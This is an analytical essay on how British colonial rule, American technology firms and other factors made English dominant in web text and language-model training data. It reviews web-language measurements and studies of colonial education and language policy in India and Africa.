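# How British Colonial Rule and American Technology Companies Made English Dominant in Internet Text, and What This Does to Language Technology

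## The historical explanation and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a program that learns, from a large body of text, to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots, translation tools and spam filters now run on such programs, and most of the text they learn from is English. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share was 93 percent for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Very little digital text exists for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A common historical explanation for the lead of English is that Britain spread the language through its empire, and American companies then built computing and the internet in English first.

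### The claim and its support

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, attributes the abundance of English data to the position of English in international business, politics and media. It calls that position "a legacy of British colonialism and American neocolonialism". Neocolonialism usually means the power that one country holds over others through trade, investment and culture, without governing them. According to the report, this history led to the erasure of regional and indigenous languages, and American technology companies then entrenched English online by releasing early standards, programming languages and social media platforms in English long before other languages.

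Nicholas and Bhatia trace the dominance of English online to nearly three hundred years in which the leading world power, first Britain and then the United States, spoke English. British governments favoured English in official language policy, partly to ease trade and partly to "modernize" the colonies, and English spread as British and later American trade came to dominate the world. American companies continue the pattern by offering their services everywhere without investing comparably in their users' languages.

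The evidence they give for this is thin. Their subject is how well language models analyse text in languages other than English, and the history takes up only a few paragraphs. The sentence about standards, programming languages and platforms has no citation. For British language policy, they cite Robert Phillipson's 1992 book *Linguistic Imperialism* and *The Linguistic Colonialism of English*, a short article in the student magazine Brown Political Review. Phillipson's book attributes the dominance of English to structural inequalities between it and other languages. The article mentions colonial schools that taught English and Western culture but gives no figures on how many people attended them. The claim may well be right, but it needs evidence from other sources.

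*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) also attributes the predominance of English in AI to imperial expansion and the technological dominance that followed it. Smart and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, add a step that the 2023 report leaves out. In many former colonies, English, French or another European language is still the official language and the main way into the courts, the legislature, the schools and formal employment. Official business is done in that language even where most people speak another, so a language with millions of speakers can have little formal writing to digitise. They argue that colonial borders made this worse. The border between Nigeria and Niger split Hausa speakers between an English-speaking and a French-speaking administration, while other borders grouped together peoples with no common language, who then used the coloniser's.

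### A chain of six links

Taken apart, the explanation runs like this:

1. Colonial schools, courts and governments taught English and required it.
2. People therefore wrote and published in English a great deal that they would otherwise have written in other languages, or not at all.
3. Engineers, most of them American, designed character codes, keyboards and programming languages around English.
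4. Online platforms launched in English and drew their users into writing it.
5. The text that developers collect to train language models is, as a result, mostly English.
6. Models trained on that text work best in English.

Each of these can be true or false separately. Colonial schools may have taught English to a small elite who wrote little. Early computers may have handled English letters far better than any others without any lasting effect, once codes for other scripts arrived. A platform can launch in English and fill up with Portuguese. A link can also be real and weak. The United States had a large, literate population that came online early, and its writing alone might have put English first on the web even if no school in India or Nigeria had ever taught the language. (Americans speak English because of British settlement, so the British and American halves of the explanation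 are not wholly separable. But settling a territory and ruling over the speakers of other languages spread a language in different ways.)

The chain also mixes causes. English may owe its place online to colonial rule, to the commercial dominance of American firms, or to the usefulness of a shared language. A Brown Political Review article that is mostly about colonialism gives an example of the last cause, describing Italian, Spanish and Chinese employees in Amsterdam who use English at the office with each other and with the Dutch. Of these countries, only parts of China were ever under British rule, and the employees need some common language. Every new speaker makes English more worth learning for the next person. However, *The Rise of English*, a book discussed on the Language on the Move podcast, describes a common language that widens economic opportunity for some people and sidelines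 others.

Colonial rule and usefulness can both help explain the dominance of English, since a language needs a head start before it becomes the obvious choice between strangers, and the empire gave English one. The explanations compete where they predict different things. If usefulness is the main cause, much of the English online should come from people in countries that Britain never ruled. If American dominance is the main cause, the English online should resemble American English.

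*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counts 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, which differ in spelling or vocabulary, in six large collections of text used to train language models. American spellings had a share of 73 percent in Wikipedia, 75 percent in a collection of web pages and 87 percent in a collection of books. Britain left its own conventions in the schools, newspapers and law of India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, so British spelling should lead if writers there and in Britain had produced most of the English in these collections. The American lead therefore counts against any explanation in which the former colonies filled the web with English. It does not show that American companies are the cause, because the large number of Americans online would produce the same result, and a student in Lagos whose spell-checker is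 set to American English also adds to the American count.

### How a language model learns from text

The last two links depend on how training works. Developers train a model on text, called the training data, which they collect mostly from web pages. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, "I was a bad student, I used to skip", a trained model gives "class" a high probability of being the next word, "rope" a low one and "clamoring" almost none.

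At the beginning the probabilities are close to random. The training program looks up which token really came next and computes an error, the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the model had given to the right token. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If p was 0.01, it is 4.6. The program then nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and moves on. Over a text of T tokens it tries to minimise the average

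L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions.

In this process, the model learns about a language from which tokens appear together and how often, without being given a grammar or a dictionary, so the amount of text matters a great deal. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a humorous blog post about the best shorts to wear in cold weather. In a small collection of text, that post could teach a model to associate shorts with cold weather, but in a large one, thousands of ordinary sentences about jackets would outweigh it. Learning uncommon words and phrases takes even more text, since they may appear only once in many thousands of pages.

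Developers have therefore trained models on more and more text. Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words in 2018, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about half a trillion in 2020, and training sets now run to trillions of tokens. Nicholas and Bhatia warned that even some high-resource languages may not have enough text for models to make the sharp gains that English models made at large scale on tasks such as adding three-digit numbers.

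Training on the same text repeatedly only partly helps. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models improve with size and data, found diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili once training began to repeat their text. Performance also depends on more than the amount of text. If developers keep adding languages to a model of fixed size, its performance in each eventually drops, an effect called the "curse of multilinguality". *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes this less to the number of languages than to the model's limited capacity and the quality and distribution of the data. Giving the smallest languages extra weight in training brought in more noisy text, and results got worse.

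A model that learns from many languages, however, can use what it learns from one in another. Suppose its Hindi text never puts the words for "cold" and "shawl" close together. If the model has connected each word with its English counterpart, and the English words often appear together, it can relate the Hindi words through the English ones. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Because of it, a shortage of text in a language does not necessarily make the model equally bad in that language, so the sixth link needs its own evidence.

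### Classes of language by resources

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text and labelled data it has. Labelled data is text to which people have added information that a computer can learn from or be tested on, such as whether an email is spam.

The classification that most later work cites comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). NLP stands for natural language processing, the field that builds language technology. The paper sorts roughly 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 ("The Left-Behinds") to 5 ("The Winners"), using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of datasets in two research catalogues to measure labelled data. It opens by comparing Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which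 had 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, but Somali had only 5,500 articles and two datasets.

Nicholas and Bhatia turned the six classes into five. They separated English from the other languages in the top class, merged the next four classes into two, and left the lowest unchanged. The table shows the situation in 2020.

| Class | Class in Joshi and colleagues | Number of languages | Examples |
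|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high-resource | 5 | 1 | English |
| High-resource | 5 | 6 | Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish |
| Medium-resource | 3 and 4 | dozens (46) | Dutch, Korean, Portuguese, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian |
| Low-resource | 1 and 2 | hundreds (241) | Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Telugu, Haitian Creole |
| Extremely low-resource | 0 | thousands (2,191 of those counted) | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian |

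The classes differ widely in how much data they have. A medium-resource language has roughly a hundredth or a thousandth as much data as English. The lowest class contains 88 percent of the languages Joshi and colleagues counted, and about a billion people speak the languages in it.

A language's number of speakers does not determine its resource class. Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian each have hundreds of millions of speakers but are only medium-resource. Hardly any data exist for Guaraní, which most of Paraguay's seven million people speak, and few datasets exist for Fula, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii et al., 2026) counts the models developers had shared for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Among languages with at least one model,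 the number of speakers accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Other factors clearly matter, though colonial history need not be one of them. The paper cites official status and the European Union's support for minority languages as reasons why Finnish and several Saami languages do so well.

Researchers use the term "low-resource" inconsistently. Nicholas and Bhatia call Assamese low-resource in one sentence and medium-resource in the next. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found definitions based variously on politics and money, the number of speakers and experts, existing data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. Two languages in the lowest class can differ in ways that a count of data misses. Warlpiri, in Australia,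 has a stable community of speakers and a purpose-built dictionary program. Numma-guhooni, in Kenya, has a quarter as many speakers, is endangered, and has no digital support. More important for the historical explanation, *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that scarcity of data has causes outside the language and can end. Arabic, for example, was once short of data but no longer is.

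The 2020 ranking still largely holds. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including text collections, models, tests, grammars and dictionaries. When two languages from different classes of the 2020 ranking were compared, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96 percent of the time. Almost three quarters of all languages scored below 10. However, the bottom class has become more mixed. Some of its languages now score as high as 60, and nearly half have at least one digital resource, although the index records only whether a resource exists, not its quality.

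## How much of the web is in English

Published estimates of the English share of the web range from about 20 percent to about 50 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people count whole websites, the language versions of each site, or single pages.

### Counting websites

The most quoted figure comes from W3Techs, a Q-Success service that surveys the technologies and languages websites use. Its *Usage of content languages broken down by web servers* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of the sites whose language it had identified were in English on 10 September 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6 percent each. The World Bank's August 2026 blog post *How well does AI speak your language?* also gives English "nearly half of global URLs", although a URL is the address of a page and W3Techs counts sites.

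W3Techs counts each website once, so a bakery's three-page site counts as much as a newspaper's whole archive. According to its *Technologies Overview*, the company surveys many millions of sites that it considers relevant, leaves out empty and duplicate ones, and treats all the blogs on wordpress.com as a single site. It usually visits only a few sample pages of each site, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

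W3Techs also appears to count each site under only one language. It explains that the shares in its surveys can add up to more than 100 percent when sites use several technologies at once, but the language shares for February 2026 in its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) add up to exactly 100 percent. The total would be higher if W3Techs counted a site in French and English under both languages.

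The same yearly series gives a reason for caution. These are some of the shares on 1 January, in percent:

| Language | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 52.2 | 49.4 |
| German | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Polish | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Turkish | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Persian | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

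A change in which sites W3Techs surveyed, or in how it detected their language, is a much more likely explanation for these shifts than a change in the web itself. A boom in English sites would have reduced every other language's share, but Turkish and Persian grew while German and Polish fell sharply, and then all four returned most of the way to their earlier levels. W3Techs replaced one source of traffic rankings, Alexa, with others in November 2022, and *Straight to the Facts*, a HostingAdvice trade article, says W3Techs draws its sample from such rankings. The switch might explain part of the fall after 2022, but not the rise before it.

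Nicholas and Bhatia's 2023 report puts English at 63.7 percent of websites, a figure from the peak of this swing and 14 percentage points above the present one. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English staying between 49.2 and 49.7 percent from August 2025 to August 2026.

### Counting language versions

OBDILCI, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet, is a civil-society organisation that has worked on the question since 1998. It argues that W3Techs files a multilingual site under English whenever the site has an English version. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* illustrates the effect with an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages:

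| Site | English pages | Spanish pages | French pages | Language if each site gets only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – | English |
| 2 | 5 | – | 5 | English |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | English |
| 4 | – | – | 2 | French |
| 5 | – | 10 | – | Spanish |

Of the 62 pages, 25 (40.3 percent) are in English. If each site is assigned only one language, and any site with English pages is counted as English, three of the five sites (60 percent) are English. French drops from 27 percent of pages to 20 percent of sites because the French pages of sites 2 and 3 are no longer counted.

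OBDILCI itself counts language versions. The five sites have eight versions between them, and three are English, or 37.5 percent. That is close to the true share for English. French also gets 37.5 percent, which is not close to its true share, because the two French pages of site 4 count as much as the ten Spanish pages of site 5.

A simple formula connects the two results for English. Let S be the number of sites, V the number of language versions and E the number of sites with an English version. Then

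E/V = (E/S) ÷ (V/S)

where V/S is the average number of versions per site. In the example V/S is 8/5, or 1.6, and 60 percent divided by 1.6 is 37.5 percent. The correction works for English only, because a count that always prefers English finds every English version and misses many of the others.

To measure V/S on real sites, OBDILCI built a program called MECILDI. The French government's language office and the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, which both promote French, paid for it. The program visits random samples of the million most visited sites in Tranco, a public ranking, and looks for every language in which each site is available. According to OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT 2*, in June 2026 67.5 percent of the sites had an English version and the average site had 3.4 versions. English accounted for 20.1 percent of all language versions, which OBDILCI calls "webpages" although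 the program does not count pages. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V2* gives 20.6 percent for a run in October.

OBDILCI is right that ignoring multilingual sites inflates English's share, but the size of its correction is much less certain. In June the program failed to process 47 percent of the sites because they were unreachable or under construction, because they blocked it, or because it could not detect their language. Nobody knows whether those sites have the same mix of languages as the rest.

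The result also depends on an extrapolation. The first version of MECILDI detects other language versions of a site only through hreflang, the standard tag for declaring them in a page's code. It found the tag on 14.9 percent of the sites. OBDILCI believes that only 40 percent of multilingual sites use the tag, so it divided 14.9 by 0.4 and published 37.3 percent as the share of sites that are multilingual. The average of 3.4 versions per site is right only if multilingual sites without the tag have as many languages as those with it, about seven and a half. That seems doubtful, since a company with twenty language versions has more reason to use the tag than a hotel with two. When OBDILCI varied the extrapolation factor over a wide range, the English share moved between 20 and 27 percent.

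An earlier check by hand put English higher still, at 29 percent. OBDILCI's *Compilation /evaluation of all identified methods* describes how its researchers looked through 1,000 random sites from the same ranking and noted every language themselves, which makes extrapolation unnecessary. They found about two language versions per site, with a lot of variation.

The two organisations' figures for popular sites do not fit together either. If W3Techs counted every site with an English version as English, its English share of the million most visited sites should be near OBDILCI's figure of 67.5 percent for sites with an English version. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) gives 47.8 percent. Either W3Techs sometimes chooses another language for such sites, or MECILDI detects too many English versions. OBDILCI's figure was only 56 percent in April and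 rose by more than eleven points in two months, while its staff were revising the program. Like the collapse of German, this rise does not look like a change in the web.

OBDILCI's count also gives translations the same weight as originals. When a Seattle company has its product pages translated into 30 languages, increasingly by machine, the count gains 30 pages in other languages for each English one. Equal weighting is reasonable for measuring what a Thai reader can find online, but it makes the count a poor guide to the languages people write in.

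### The web beyond the most visited sites

None of this establishes English's share of the whole web. Only 2.8 percent of the language versions on the million most visited sites were Chinese in April 2026, and OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) attributes this low figure to the ranking of sites, because the ranking's sources mostly cover traffic to Western sites. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* puts English at 20.1 percent of the whole web and Chinese at 19.0 percent.

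Those two numbers come from a model that Pimienta, Blanco and de Oliveira (2023) describe in *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*. They estimate how many speakers of each language are online in each country, assume that the amount of content in a language roughly follows that number, and adjust the result with indicators such as traffic, subscriptions and the languages that common applications support. OBDILCI describes the results as approximate, with a margin of about 20 percent either way. Because the model is built on the assumption that content follows speakers, it is of little use for testing the historical explanation, which is about why English has more text than its number of speakers would suggest.

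The assumption also fits India poorly. OBDILCI's *English@Web* argues that a language's share of content is hardly ever less than half its share of internet users. But OBDILCI's researchers found English on 92 percent of sites under .in, the Indian national domain, and Hindi, which 42 percent of Indians speak, on 5 percent. Vietnamese came third, ahead of Tamil and Bengali, probably because many addresses redirect to gaming sites. OBDILCI's *The desertic web of indigenous, vernacular, local or minority languages* (2026) acknowledges that local languages were much less present there and in many other domains than the organisation had expected. Some Hindi sites will be under .com instead, but probably not enough to close a gap this large.

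The share of English on the whole web can also be estimated without the model. OBDILCI estimates that the average site on the whole web has 1.6 language versions, far fewer than the most visited sites have. *Exploratory Analysis of a Terabyte Scale Web Corpus* (2014) found that 94 percent of sites had a single language, although its data included only one page from most of them. Dividing W3Techs' 49.5 percent by 1.6 gives 31 percent, about 1.5 times the model's result. W3Techs' sample is neither the whole web nor the top million sites, so this figure is rough, but it comes from OBDILCI's own formula. The evidence supports little more precision than an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of language versions are in English.

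### Counting pages

Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an archive of two to three billion web addresses roughly every month, and developers build many training sets from it. It runs a language detector on each HTML page. The detector can recognise 160 languages and name up to three per page, and Common Crawl (2024) assigns the page to the first one listed. The detector makes mistakes, particularly with smaller languages, and a later section covers these errors.

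By this count English has about two fifths of the pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets Common Crawl's page shares beside each language's share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Pages in Common Crawl (%) | Speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
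| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

English has more than twice the share of web pages that its number of speakers would predict, but German and Japanese, which Britain did not spread, have more than three times theirs. Germany and Japan are rich countries where most people have been online for a long time. The United States and Britain have the same advantages, and any explanation of English dominance has to account for them. English differs from German and Japanese mainly in how many people know it. The 18.5 percent figure for English speakers includes people who learned it as a second language, many of whom presumably write more in their first language.

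Each page also gets only one label, even if it contains several languages. If the detector lists Chinese first and English second, the page counts only as Chinese. The 42.1 percent therefore leaves out the English on such pages and includes some text in other languages on pages labelled English.

Common Crawl's figure is hard to reconcile with OBDILCI's estimate. If OBDILCI is right, a count of pages should put English near 25 percent, because it counts each language of a multilingual site separately and so avoids the fault that OBDILCI finds in W3Techs. OBDILCI cites one page count with such a result, from the web-filtering company Netsweeper, which reported in 2023 that 26.3 percent of 12 billion pages were in English and 19.8 percent in Chinese. Netsweeper has not explained its method, however, and did not answer OBDILCI's questions. Common Crawl, whose method is public, finds much more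 English and much less Chinese than Netsweeper does.

One reason may be that a site's language versions differ in size. If a site has thousands of pages in English and twenty in Thai, OBDILCI counts each language once, while Common Crawl can collect far more English pages than Thai ones.

A crawler also reaches only part of the web. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a study of repeated web crawls, notes that Common Crawl's published statistics describe the crawl and do not model the web behind it. Crawlers find many pages by following links, and links lead disproportionately to English pages. *Mapping an Audience Centric World Wide Web* (2016) cites a Google study of pages from 2008, in which sites linked almost exclusively to others in their own language or in English. On Urdu pages, 43 percent of the links went to English pages. A crawler that follows such links will probably collect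 a larger share of English than a random sample of the web would contain.

Despite that bias, Common Crawl's figure is just as relevant to training language models, because a model learns from the pages that a crawler has collected. A Hindi page that no crawler reached has no effect on the model. The 42 percent is therefore the right starting point for estimating what goes into a model, even if the true share of English on the web is 25 percent.

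Tokens are a better unit than pages, because training minimises the average error over tokens, and a long page contributes more of them than a short one. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset collected from German academic websites, German and English together made up 76 percent of the HTML documents but only 65 percent of the tokens. Latin made up 0.3 percent of the documents but 4.3 percent of the tokens, because of a small number of very long texts. Developers also filter and reweight what they take from a crawl, so the English share of a finished training set can be far from 42 percent. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that 57 percent of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face was in English alone, and another 30 percent was in collections that include English.

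### The fall since the 1990s

English once had a much larger share of the web. *Estimation of English and non-English Language Use on the WWW* (Grefenstette and Nioche, 2000) cites a count of 634 million pages in the index of the search engine Excite, 71 percent of them in English. Grefenstette and Nioche proposed estimating the number of words in each language instead of the number of pages.

The best-known series from those years comes from researchers who now work at OBDILCI. They chose words with close equivalents in English, German and six Romance languages, looked up how many pages search engines reported for each word, and worked out each language's size relative to English. In a study that UNESCO published in 2009, they put English at 75 percent of pages in 1998 and 45 percent in 2005. Their estimate then stayed at 45 percent until the study ended, but they suspected that search engines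 were indexing English pages more thoroughly and that the real share was still falling. The search engines' counts became unreliable after 2007, and the researchers had to give up the method.

People also disagreed about the numbers then. The library organisation OCLC tested websites at randomly generated internet addresses and found no decline in English between 1999 and 2002. OBDILCI considers those results statistically worthless because each came from a single sample. But OCLC counted sites while the UNESCO study estimated pages, so their results could have differed even with perfect samples. For the same reason, the 45 percent figure for 2005 and W3Techs' 55.6 percent for 2015 do not show that English recovered.

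It is fairly certain that the English share of web pages fell before 2005, as the mix of people online changed. *Mapping an Audience Centric World Wide Web* cites an estimate that native English speakers fell from 80 percent of internet users in 1996 to under 30 percent in 2006, while English pages fell from 75 percent of the web to 45 percent. This suggests that much of the early dominance of English came from Americans being online first. But the share of pages fell less than the share of native speakers. Either native speakers were publishing more per person than everyone else, or many people whose first language was not English had begun to publish in it. Colonial schooling could help explain only the second possibility.

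## How British rule spread English, and whether it was imposed or chosen

Many people whose first language is not English write in English because their secondary school or university taught in it. In the former British colonies, colonial governments usually began this practice. They taught English to a small minority, but this minority went on to write the laws, newspapers and textbooks. Colonial schooling could therefore increase the amount of English text far more than the number of English speakers.

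### English for the colleges in India

The East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, at first spent its education money on traditional learning in languages such as Sanskrit, Arabic and Persian. By the early 1820s some of its administrators thought this was a waste. The committee in charge was still divided when Thomas Babington Macaulay, the legal member of the Governor-General's council, wrote his Minute on education in February 1835. Macaulay could not read Sanskrit or Arabic, but he rated one shelf of a good European library as highly as all the literature of India and Arabia. He wanted the Company to teach Western subjects in English.

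Lord Bentinck, the Governor-General, agreed. His 1835 decision, usually called the English Education Act, reserved the government's education funds for teaching European literature and science in English. The Sanskrit and Arabic colleges stayed open, after students of the Calcutta madrasa petitioned against its closure, but new students would get no stipends. Bentinck also ended the committee's large spending on printing works in those languages.

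Macaulay thought the Company too poor to educate the mass of the people, so he proposed teaching English only to a class of "interpreters between us and the millions whom we govern". Members of this class would then add scientific terms to the Indian languages and pass on what they knew. In 1854 Sir Charles Wood, the minister responsible for the Company, set out a similar division between English and the local languages in a despatch to India. Primary schools were to teach in the local languages, secondary schools in both the local language and English, and colleges in English. Universities modelled on the University of London opened in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in 1857.

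Under this system, Indians went on learning to read in their own languages but studied law, medicine and chemistry in English. A student who went from a Bengali primary school to Calcutta University learned the vocabulary of chemistry in English, and would have found it easier to write about the subject in English afterwards. Their readers had also been trained in English. An English textbook could sell in every province, while a Bengali one could sell only where people read Bengali. When graduates of such universities began to type, they were already used to English as the language of professional writing. This is the most plausible explanation of how the decisions of 1835 and 1854 led to the present situation, in which OBDILCI finds English on 92 percent of sites under India's national domain. It is an inference from how the schools worked, though, and independent India could have changed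 the system.

Many Indians wanted to learn English. Private colleges in Bengal were teaching in it before 1835, for families who thought their sons would gain more from understanding the British than from classical poetry. Macaulay cited this demand when he argued for English education, and pointed out that the government had to pay students to learn Sanskrit and Arabic. But government policy was a large part of the reason for the demand. English led to jobs in the East India Company's offices and warehouses, and the government was replacing Persian with English in administration and the higher courts.

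### Why African states kept English

Most African states kept the colonial language when they became independent. Laitin and Ramachandran (2024), in *Switching to English in Rwanda's Educational Curriculum*, name Eritrea, Ethiopia and Tanzania as the only countries in sub-Saharan Africa that offer all of primary school in an indigenous language. Secondary schools across the region teach in a European language.

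The political scientist Ericka Albaugh estimated in 2014 that, on average, under a fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa could speak their country's official colonial language, after more than fifty years of official use. Her figures for former British territories include 20.5 percent in Zambia, 10 percent in Ghana, 7.5 percent in Uganda and 5 percent in Malawi. The figure is about 9 percent in both Benin and Niger, which France ruled. These estimates depend on how well someone must speak a language to count as a speaker, but a looser standard would probably still exclude most people in many of these countries.

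*Linguistic Diversity, Official Language Choice and Nation Building* (Laitin and Ramachandran, 2015) explains the choice of official language as a coordination problem. Each language group would gain most if its own language were made official and something if a neighbour's were, but a new official language is useful only if enough people adopt it. The courts and schools already work in the colonial language, so anyone who keeps using it gets some benefit even if the groups never agree. The more the local languages differ, the less each group gains by accepting another's, and the safer the colonial language looks. Groups also care about status, and may prefer a foreign language to one that raises a rival group above them. If no local language has a written tradition, the state must also pay to develop a standard spelling and vocabulary before it can print textbooks in one.

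The data fit this account well. Laitin and Ramachandran's *Language Policy as the Culprit of Africa's Growth Tragedy* reports that all 70 countries where a major language had its own written tradition made an indigenous language official, alone or alongside the colonial one. All 53 countries without such a tradition kept the colonial language as an official language, alone or alongside an indigenous one. India, which has several written traditions and great diversity, has both Hindi and English as official languages.

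English survived in Africa partly because independent governments chose to keep it. Tanzania, which Britain also ruled, chose Swahili. But European powers had partly shaped the conditions for these choices by drawing borders that put so many language groups in one state and by leaving behind institutions that worked in only one language.

### What schooling in a distant language does

If schools teach in a language that most children do not know, they may produce few confident writers in any language. Laitin and Ramachandran (2016), in *Language Policy and Human Development*, tested whether countries whose official language is remote from what people speak do worse in health and education. They take the distance between two languages from the family trees that linguists draw. It is 0 for the same language, 1 for languages from different families, and in between for languages that share some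 branches. A country's score is the average over its population:

D = Σ sᵢdᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of people in group i and dᵢ is the distance of their language from the official one. If 60 percent of people speak the official language at home and 40 percent speak a language from another family, D is 0.4. If English is the official language and everyone speaks a language of the Niger-Congo family, such as Yoruba, D is 1.

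In one of their regressions, which covers 137 countries and controls for income at independence, a country with a D of 1 has a Human Development Index 1.37 standard deviations lower than a country with a D of 0. The index combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But language could have had no effect on this gap. Poor states may have kept the colonial language because they could not afford to replace it, or some other misfortune may have caused both the poverty and the language policy.

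To deal with this, Laitin and Ramachandran used an instrument, a third quantity that should affect development only by way of language policy. They chose a country's distance from the few places where people invented writing. Countries near those places were more likely to have a written language of their own when colonial rule ended, and so to make it official. With y for development and z for distance from the origins of writing, the estimated effect is

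effect = Cov(y, z) ÷ Cov(D, z)

or how strongly development varies with z, divided by how strongly language policy does. The result is −1.38, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.96 to −0.80, almost the same as the ordinary estimate.

*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 articles that used this method, including the 2016 language study. In 68 of the 70 analyses, the estimate with the instrument was larger than the estimate without it, typically more than three times as large. The researchers suspect that invalid instruments are the main reason. The language study has no such gap, and its instrument predicts language policy fairly strongly.

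But the instrument very likely does not work through language alone, and no statistical test with a single instrument could show that it did. Laitin and Ramachandran themselves connect early writing with regions where people could store grain and needed to keep records. Those regions also had early cities, states and long-distance trade, which may have helped their later development in many other ways. If so, −1.38 includes the effects of this history and overstates the effect of language policy.

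The measure of distance between languages is also crude. It puts Hindi closer to English than to Tamil, because Hindi and English are both Indo-European and Tamil is not, although Hindi and Tamil speakers have lived beside each other for centuries. A reader of the 2016 article objected that many Africans speak several languages, often from different families, so the distance from one mother tongue is a poor guide to which languages they find hard to learn.

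Evidence from schools is more direct. In north-western Cameroon, which Britain once administered, children normally start school in English. Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter (2016), in *Language of Instruction and Student Learning*, followed pupils at twelve schools that taught the first three grades in Kom, the local language, before switching to English. They compared them with pupils at twelve similar schools that used English from the start. The scores below combine English and mathematics and are out of 100.

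| Grade | Score, Kom first | Score, English throughout | Pupils tested (Kom first / English throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 16 | 323 / 335 |
| 3 | 45 | 23 | 166 / 100 |
| 5 | 28 | 24 | 85 / 39 |

The pupils who started in Kom also did better in English, scoring 42 on the English part of the test in grade 3, while the others scored 23. Two years after the change to English, most of the advantage had gone, and both groups were learning very little.

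The experiment has several weaknesses. Education inspectors picked the Kom schools because they seemed to be doing badly, and the researchers matched the other schools to them by location, size and type instead of assigning schools at random. The Kom schools got free textbooks, while parents at the other schools had to buy them and often did not. Most of the children had left by grade 5. The weakest pupils were the most likely to leave, and more pupils left the English schools, which probably makes the later gaps look smaller than they were. *The legacy of colonial language policies and their impact on student learning* (Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter, 2019), the published version of the study, adds that pupils who started in Kom were 22 percentage points more likely to be present in grade 3. Still, a lead of 36 points in grade 1 is hard to explain by free textbooks alone.

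Rwanda made the opposite change. In 2008 its government made English the language of teaching, replacing Kinyarwanda, which 99 percent of the population speak, in primary schools and French in secondary schools. Laitin and Ramachandran compared the affected age groups with the same age groups in neighbouring Burundi, which did not change its policy. The Rwandan children completed about half a year less of school than the comparison would predict, or a full year less near the border, and the share who could read a whole sentence was seven to nine percentage points lower. The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend in education. People aged 19 to 32 in 2008 fit that assumption but older people do not, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The loss also reflects the haste of the change, since teachers had only a crash course in English and at most 5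 percent of Rwandans spoke it.

English-medium schooling seems to be a poor way to teach people to write English. Where it fails, it also leaves fewer people able to write in their own language, and the few students who succeed learn to do their formal writing in English. As a result, a country can end up with most of its documents in English even though hardly anyone there speaks it.

### Phillipson and his critics

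Robert Phillipson's *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992), which Nicholas and Bhatia cite for British language policy, is the best-known argument that English spread through power. Phillipson argues that the dominance of English depends on creating and constantly renewing "structural and cultural inequalities between English and other languages" (quoted in *英語言語帝国主義,言語差別,英語覇権*, a 2013 post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English). Structural inequalities are material, such as how institutions and money are divided between languages, while cultural inequalities lie in attitudes and the principles that teachers follow. Phillipson classes this as linguicism, by which he means ideas, institutions and practices that keep power and resources unequally divided between groups with different languages.

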